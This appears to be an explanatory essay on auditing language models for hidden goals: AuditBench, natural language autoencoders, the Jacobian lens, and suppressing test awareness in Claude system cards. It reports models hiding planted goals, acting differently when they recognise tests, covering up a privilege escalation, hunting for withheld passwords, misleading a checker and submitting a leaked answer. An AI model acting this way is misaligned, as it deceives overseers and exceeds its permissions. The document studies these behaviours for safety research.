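That exercise comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 the goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training.

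*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. That paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including preferences for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

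A user who asks this model for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate. The investigators had to find the single goal behind this and dozens of other odd behaviors, such as asking users for tips.

Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could find a model's planted goal by talking to the model or inspecting its internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave the task to an AI agent, which can repeat it any number of times.

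Their agent succeeded when it had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data.

Searching the data directly is simpler. In the researchers' own later runs, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages and looked mostly there.

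### AuditBench's 56 models

A test on one model with one goal provides little evidence about auditing in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one per copy. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers made four versions for each behaviour, for a total of 56 models. Half learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

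The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it wrote ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
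| A second model writes many prompts that make the target produce the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many opening words that the target's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. They work by taking the target model out of the role in which it learned not to disclose its goal. For example, when the model that flatters Anthropic's staff had to write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed its goal by inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

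Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points for both the document-trained and conversation-trained models. Steering towards honesty did worst because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things.

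Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. One exception was with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With either of two tools that don't use activations, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16.

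In another case, the autoencoder showed features for programming competitions. This was a good clue, because the target cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The success rates therefore depend partly on the agent's skill, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may learn more from the same tools.

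### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces sentences instead of lists of features. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. Training and using them involves the following steps.

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually from a layer past the middle.
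2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which that activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description made up of a few short passages.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation of its own.
4. The software measures the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

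Unprepared copies fail at this because the verbalizer, which has never received an activation as input, writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to the chosen token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this training also keeps the pair from settling on descriptions that are useful to the reconstructor but unreadable to people. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

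The score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean is (0.5, 0.5).

| Original activation | Squared distance from the mean | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.18 |
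| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.5 | | 0.14 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always answered (0.5, 0.5) would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVEs of 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished autoencoders.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token takes too much compute to be practical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

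### Why a good reconstruction can contain invented details

The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. In one case the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that the text didn't mention. That false detail could still help the reconstruction, because it links the activation to Korean history. A wrong detail can also have very little effect on the reward if it concerns the 20% to 40% of the variation that the autoencoder doesn't capture.

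Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for made-up claims by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split them into separate claims and compare each with the text. False claims were common, and longer training did not make them less common. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that were repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

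They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

The two copies might also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that readers can't see. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

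The most direct check reused the couplet about the starving rabbit with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model along the difference between the two activations. At a high enough strength, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

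Most of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead its grader", which nobody can verify that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes and to confirm important findings by another method.

### Finding the motive without the training data

The researchers then tried the tool on the model that secretly seeks high scores from reward models. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the 2025 paper. It succeeded only if its report went beyond listing the chocolate and the tips and showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

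Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the planted goal 12% to 15% of the time when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found autoencoder output in which the chocolate was described as an instance of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but never showed why the model included it.

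The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the first-stage data found the Oxford documents without it and did not benefit from it.

A 13% success rate is low, though repetition would help. If ten runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The developer would still need a way to pick out the right report from ten, most of which missed the motive.

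The researchers also trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. A real auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose. The choice mattered, because autoencoders for a later layer revealed individual preferences of the model but nothing about reward models.

The verbalizer also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained whatever that model had learned from the Oxford documents. Its output about the paper may have come partly from those weights instead of the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own experiments, which can't separate the activation's effect on the verbalizer's output from the effect of the verbalizer's priors.

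*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test using three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word, and a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, even though all three read the same text. It couldn't have learned the words in training or inferred them from the text, so the differences must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports recovering the secret word from most models of this kind.

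These descriptions can also reveal things that a model fails to report when asked. For *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked the small model Qwen3-8B about facts that a text only hints at, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They gave it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its activations from reading the text. Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

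A single word or a native language is much simpler than a motive, so these results support the method but don't show that it can uncover complicated goals.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), a method that takes less compute because it doesn't train a second model to write descriptions. It looks for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

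The researchers calculate how a very small change to an activation h would change the activations in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They then average this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading of that activation.

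Averaging matters because a direction can affect a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in one text and 0.8 in another, an average of 0.7. A push along a second direction raises the score by 0.7 in the first text and lowers it by 0.7 in the second. That averages to zero, so the lens links only the first direction to "spider".

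The main experiment tests whether the model uses these directions. When Claude was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts without changing anything else. Claude then answered 6.

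When repeated on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6".

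Some processing doesn't depend on these directions. When Claude read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

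The lens also reads only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, and some of its readings make no sense to anyone.

For the model with the planted goal of pleasing reward models, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was unrelated to them, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without that goal. The difference is clear, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and guess what they meant.

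### Planted goals and unplanned ones

All 56 models in AuditBench have deliberately planted behaviours. Developers worry more about goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, and auditors who can find planted behaviours may not be able to find those.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the way the models acquired their behaviours is a reason for doubt. They cite Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually over months of varied training might be spread more widely and harder to find.

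How a goal is planted makes a large difference even within AuditBench. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group is most like a future commercial model.

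The documents are a particular problem for the results on activations. The model that pleases reward models was trained on documents that named its goal, which tied the words "reward model" and "bias" to its behaviour. Tools that turn activations into words may be good at finding such labels, but no document would name a goal that a model picked up by accident.

Planting can also make a goal harder to find. The AuditBench models often confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A model that acquired a goal by accident might never have learned to hide it, so asking could work better than these tests suggest.

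Auditors in these games also know that there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always make ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a harmless model. A developer would need to know that rate before delaying a release because of an audit.

Some experiments come closer to the unplanned case. Gurnee and colleagues tested a model that had read documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat during training on real ones. It then misbehaved in other ways that nobody had directly trained. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which rarely appeared in a comparison model. But many of these words already appeared after the model had read the documents, before it had practiced cheating, so the lens may have been picking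 up the subject of the documents as much as an intention.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a test on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Here too, researchers had deliberately caused the misalignment. Natural language autoencoders detected it better than a method that used only the model's answers, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing a model before and after training.

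The best evidence from an accidental fault concerns a habit, not a goal. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic trace this to faulty training data. A benchmark could collect models with faults like this one, which developers have already explained by other means, and mix them with models that have no known fault. It would test whether auditors can find problems nobody planted and measure how often they raise false alarms.

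Until then, failure in these games is more informative than success. A tool that can't find a goal when a document describes it is unlikely to find one when no document does, but a tool that succeeds may depend on the document.

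## Interpretability evidence in Claude release reports

Pre-release assessments differ from auditing games because nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with the model. Anthropic has used evidence from inside the model in these assessments since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and it publishes the results in each model's system card. Much of this evidence concerns whether Claude behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

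### Why a recognised test proves little

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a staged scenario may behave differently in it, so the test gives the developer little idea of how the model behaves elsewhere.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves at rate r, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

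r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, n is only the number of tests it doesn't recognise.

| Tests the model does not recognise | Highest rate consistent with a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |

A model that recognised 990 of the 1,000 tests could misbehave in a quarter of real situations and still pass them all.

This problem has already spoiled at least one outside assessment. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a testing organisation, two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but Claude mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov quotes the system card's account of this and guesses that Apollo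 had no access to the model's internals.

### How to suppress awareness of a test

Anthropic looks for the direction in a model's activations that represents being tested, and steers against it while the tests run. Training the model not to mention tests wouldn't help, because it could still recognise them. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes this steering method most fully.

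1. An automated pipeline writes pairs of similar prompts. In one, an AI agent recognises that somebody is testing it, and in the other it doesn't.
2. The researchers record the model's activations on both and subtract one set from the other, which gives a direction for each layer.
3. They rerun the behavioural tests while pushing the activations a small distance the opposite way.
4. They compare the results with ordinary runs, and with runs in which they suppress an unrelated direction.

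For Mythos Preview, the researchers made three such directions, which represent being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when nobody is watching. They made the unrelated directions from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Without these for comparison, they couldn't tell whether a push in any direction would make the model behave worse.

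The push was about a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle layer, roughly the limit before the model began to produce strange outputs.

If the model behaves just as well with the direction suppressed, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on recognising the test. If it behaves much worse, the original results overstated how well it behaves. Both conclusions assume that suppressing the direction removes the model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else.

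### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations related to being tested. Anthropic ran them in honeypot tests and in longer conversations with an automated auditor, to supplement behavioural tests for flattery, bias and sabotage. It also looked for internal signs of evaluation awareness and compared the model's representations at different points in training.

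Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly because Claude became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives the model before a conversation). Other kinds of misbehaviour changed little.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's two explanations. The worrying one is that Claude would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. The other is that Claude recognises misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, and would do the same with a real criminal. If so, suppression removes a safeguard that also works outside tests.

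Mowshowitz complains that it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right, and he has a point. Anthropic could measure how often the representation of being tested is active when real users attempt misuse. If it usually is, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Interpretability supported this claim, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The second claim depends much more on evaluation awareness, because a model would have to detect when it was being tested to hide its goals.

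### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a measurement of Claude's unstated awareness of being tested. The researchers used an activation verbalizer, which turns activations into text as a natural language autoencoder does. They applied it just before each of Claude's replies, where the model often stores information about what it is about to write. A language model then graded each description for signs that Claude had recognised a test. The researchers left out scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring.

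| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Replies in tests with no sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Replies in tests with ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Replies in tests with awareness, mostly unstated | 7.6% |
| Conversations in tests with unstated awareness | 28.7% |
| Replies in real coding sessions with unstated awareness | about 0.3% |

Anthropic's summary puts the share at about 29% of test transcripts, which matches the figure for conversations. A single test can contain dozens of conversations because the automated auditor can rewind and start again. A majority of whole tests showed some unstated awareness. Anthropic thinks this may partly be because the auditor talks more openly about testing in debriefings late in some tests.

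The last row is a control. In about 2,700 replies from 465 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested a test only seven times, so the method doesn't flag every conversation as a test. But routine coding is very different from a staged moral crisis, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms might be more common in tense real situations. A probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The 29% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

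In one conversation that both methods flagged, a simulated credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to some accounts and hinted at suicide. Claude gently offered crisis-line details and, in its written reasoning, treated the customer as a person who might be in distress. The verbalizer's descriptions of the same replies referred to a safety test with a grading rubric.

Claude was particularly likely to recognise a test when it faced being shut down, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or came across evidence of wrongdoing. If it had recognised 29% of tests at random, this would hardly matter, because in the earlier example 710 of the 1,000 tests would still count, and a clean result would rule out rates above 0.4% instead of 0.3%. But the tests it tended to recognise are the ones that matter most to anyone worried about a model seeking power. Anthropic saw no obvious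 difference in Claude's scores on these tests, which is mildly reassuring.

The company concluded that it had a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations, based on the low rate and its other evidence.

The verbalizer also detected awareness of graders in Claude during training. In one task, Claude was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable at the top of its script declaring that it had used none. Based on Claude's activations, the verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a checker, though Claude's written output never mentioned a grader. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness caused Claude to add the variable.

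### What happened when Anthropic suppressed it

The suppression experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview. Suppressing the three directions made Claude mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. As with Opus 4.6, the largest increase was in helping people with misuse. Following harmful system prompts and deceiving users unprompted increased less. The deception was mild, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

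Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. This comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, so the result counts in its favour.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company relied mainly on monitoring its own staff's use of the model, because real work contains no test for the model to recognise. But ordinary work seldom includes extreme or hostile situations, so Anthropic used the suppression results to cover those. It had also begun giving the model real tools and copies of real code during tests, but it hadn't measured how much this helped and largely didn't rely on it.

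Anthropic judged the risk that evaluation awareness had undermined its assessment to be low. But it admitted having no direct evidence that suppressing that awareness would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, and it hadn't used suppression in its most realistic tests. Overall, it judged the danger from misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

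Suppression also played a small part in an earlier decision. Before letting staff use the first version of Mythos Preview for autonomous work, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours and ran about a dozen quick checks. One was an automated audit in which the model's awareness of being tested was suppressed. The checks found no coherent misaligned goals, and staff got access on 24 February.

The most worrying incidents were discovered only afterwards, through monitoring of that use. For example, Claude had searched a computer's memory for passwords and access keys that its users had deliberately withheld. Anthropic blames the late discovery on the short window, the small group of testers and the difficulty of simulating very long work sessions. Suppression can't fix those problems because it can't reveal behaviour that the test scenarios never prompt.

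### A cover-up in a coding session

Interpretability provided a different kind of evidence when Anthropic investigated the incidents. In one internal coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview needed to edit files that it didn't have permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and wrote a comment explaining that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

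The comment is plausible enough that a busy reviewer might have accepted it. But a sparse autoencoder feature for strategic manipulation was active while Claude ran the cleanup, and the verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the line that triggered the exploit.

Cases like this support the claim that the model's activations represented concealment while it was concealing something. Anthropic draws the slightly stronger conclusion that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The label on a feature can be wrong, and a verbalizer can invent details. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either alone, but Anthropic doesn't report switching off the concealment feature to see whether Claude would still have hidden the change. Claude had also called its own plan "sneaky", so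 a careful reader of the transcript would have had reason to be suspicious without the interpretability evidence.

In another session, interpretability evidence helped distinguish an accident from a choice. Claude had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active. Claude then submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

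Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none in the final version of the model.

### The cards after Mythos Preview

Later models still recognise tests. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. Results from Petri, Anthropic's public testing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic trusted its own finding. It left its overall assessment of the risk unchanged.

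Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that the models don't always put into words. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them, as Mythos Preview had.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. A month later, Anthropic stated in an update to its safety roadmap that all its recent system cards, which would include the one for Opus 5.5, contain evidence from interpretability. The statement gives no results for individual models, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 behaved differently under suppression or how much the evidence counted.

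### The roadmap goal and its retirement

Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 October. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company promised systematic alignment assessments that would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research" and said it would test its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It also said it would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

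Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability but only moderate confidence in the parts that did, partly because interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the release date.

On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), interpretability had become an important part of the company's alignment assessments. Anthropic had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed.

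The update shows that Anthropic uses interpretability regularly, but the original aim was harder to meet, because evidence can appear in every system card without adding anything to what behavioural tests found. There is a fair case that interpretability did add something for Mythos Preview, since no behavioural test could have measured unstated awareness. Anthropic doesn't make that case in the update, or explain what "meaningful signal" would have to include.

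Anthropic has not replaced the goal. It says it needs time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, and for now it explicitly keeps only its commitment to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Later on the same page, it still expects to consistently carry out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as early as 2027. This expectation has no date or test of its own now that the goal has been dropped.

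### What else suppression might change

The results for Mythos Preview give a reason to doubt that suppression changes only awareness. In separate experiments on destructive coding actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic steered an early version of the model with directions for emotions. Steering it toward feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model then thought for longer before acting.

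A direction for being tested could easily include some wariness, since people who suspect a test tend to be on guard. Suppressing it might then make Claude less careful, and misbehaviour would rise even if Claude had never behaved well because it suspected a test. The sentences about trains can't rule this out, because they have nothing to do with caution. A better control would suppress a direction for caution in situations without testing.

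Steering can also produce the same result for different reasons. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, Claude stopped hunting for passwords because it refused the task as unsafe. Claude also stopped when Anthropic weakened the feature, but this time because it never considered looking for passwords and went about the task in ordinary ways. A change in behaviour under steering is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of what a feature normally does.

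Suppression may also change too little. Mowshowitz notes that in Opus 4.6 it reduced how often Claude mentioned tests but may have had little effect on its unstated awareness of them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that stated awareness fell but doesn't say whether unstated awareness also fell. If Claude still recognised the tests and had only stopped mentioning them, the small changes in deception and power-seeking would be much less reassuring. Anthropic could check this by running the verbalizer again during the tests with suppression.

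The best check of the approach would be to try it on a model known to misbehave only when it thinks nobody is testing it. In the risk update, Anthropic cites a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as some support for this kind of steering in general, but acknowledges that nobody has shown it works in Anthropic's own tests.

Anthropic has tested its wider audit on models with known faults. In the latest of four such exercises, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although it had caught the misaligned models in the earlier exercises. Anthropic's separate monitoring did detect it. The exercise confirms that an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no faults that appear only in unusual conditions.

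### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic chooses the tests, runs the suppression experiments and judges the results of both. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company promises in its current policy to make a good argument for safety, but that "They decide what is a good argument".

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 risk report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals.

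METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could hardly have hidden such goals. It expected models to recognise that the scenarios were artificial, and thought that relying on them without analysing evaluation awareness in depth weakened the case. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more. It recommended deeper work on evaluation awareness and disguised reasoning.

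METR added that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use in which Opus 4.6 had caused no major incident. That evidence is reasonable, but it exists only after a model's release, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release that model.

When METR asked questions during its review, Anthropic told it privately that one of the experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse in it than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

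But METR was mainly checking arguments and documents. Its list of evidence includes its own measurements of Opus 4.6's capabilities but no experiments on the model's activations. An outsider could repeat the suppression test only if Anthropic provided a way to steer Claude. METR later assessed risks at several companies in a pilot, and wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this pilot, too, "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

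Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a policy proposal on what access such evaluators need, who should fund them and how to protect their independence. The suppression test would be a good first task for them, especially if Anthropic didn't choose the control directions.

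### Whether the evidence has changed a release

Neither the Mythos Preview card nor the accompanying risk update attributes any delay or restriction to interpretability. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability. It had also planned the 24-hour hold before internal use because of the model's capabilities, and the suppressed audit helped to end that hold.

Interpretability has had more effect on training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly checked samples of training transcripts for features linked to deception, cheating and similar concepts, and sometimes fixed problems it found this way. One flagged transcript came from a faulty exercise in which Claude was supposed to delete files but had no tool for doing so. Claude emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Rewarding that solution could have taught the model to ignore restrictions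 it represented as moral. Anthropic never trained Claude directly on these features, which helps preserve them as the independent check Amodei wanted.

It is unclear what result would stop a release. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would have counted against its conclusion about Opus 4.6. Misbehaviour rose under suppression in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and each time Anthropic called the rise modest and kept its verdict of very low risk.

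## Written reasoning as evidence of how a model decides

Anthropic had to look inside Claude to find that it was aware of being tested when it didn't say so. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, is easier to read, and OpenAI makes wide use of it. A second model, called a monitor, reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In August 2026 OpenAI described plans to expand this monitoring. In September it released GPT-6 Astra and reported that Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's.

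### What a model has to write down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning can reveal what a model is doing. One is necessity, meaning that a model has to write down intermediate steps when a calculation is long enough. Suppose a small model can do only one multiplication at a time and has to work out 17 × 23 × 19. It multiplies 17 by 23 and writes 391, then reads that back and multiplies it by 19 to get 7,429. If someone changed the 391 to 400, the model should multiply 400 by 19 and answer 7,600.

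Written reasoning can also show how a model decides because models often think out loud even when they don't need to. Some models that misbehaved first wrote things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage".

Necessity is the more dependable reason, but it applies only to the steps of a task, not the motive. The model needs to write down 391 to compute the product, but not its reason for computing it. Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task, the text may contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning. They also leave open whether all of the most serious harms would require hard reasoning.

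Readers also can't always tell which of a model's written thoughts affected its decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often wrote about which targets it was allowed to attack, then attacked others, so it hadn't simply overlooked the limits. Astra also often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, but the institute couldn't tell how much that thought influenced its actions.

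### How often models mention a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention something known to have changed their answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

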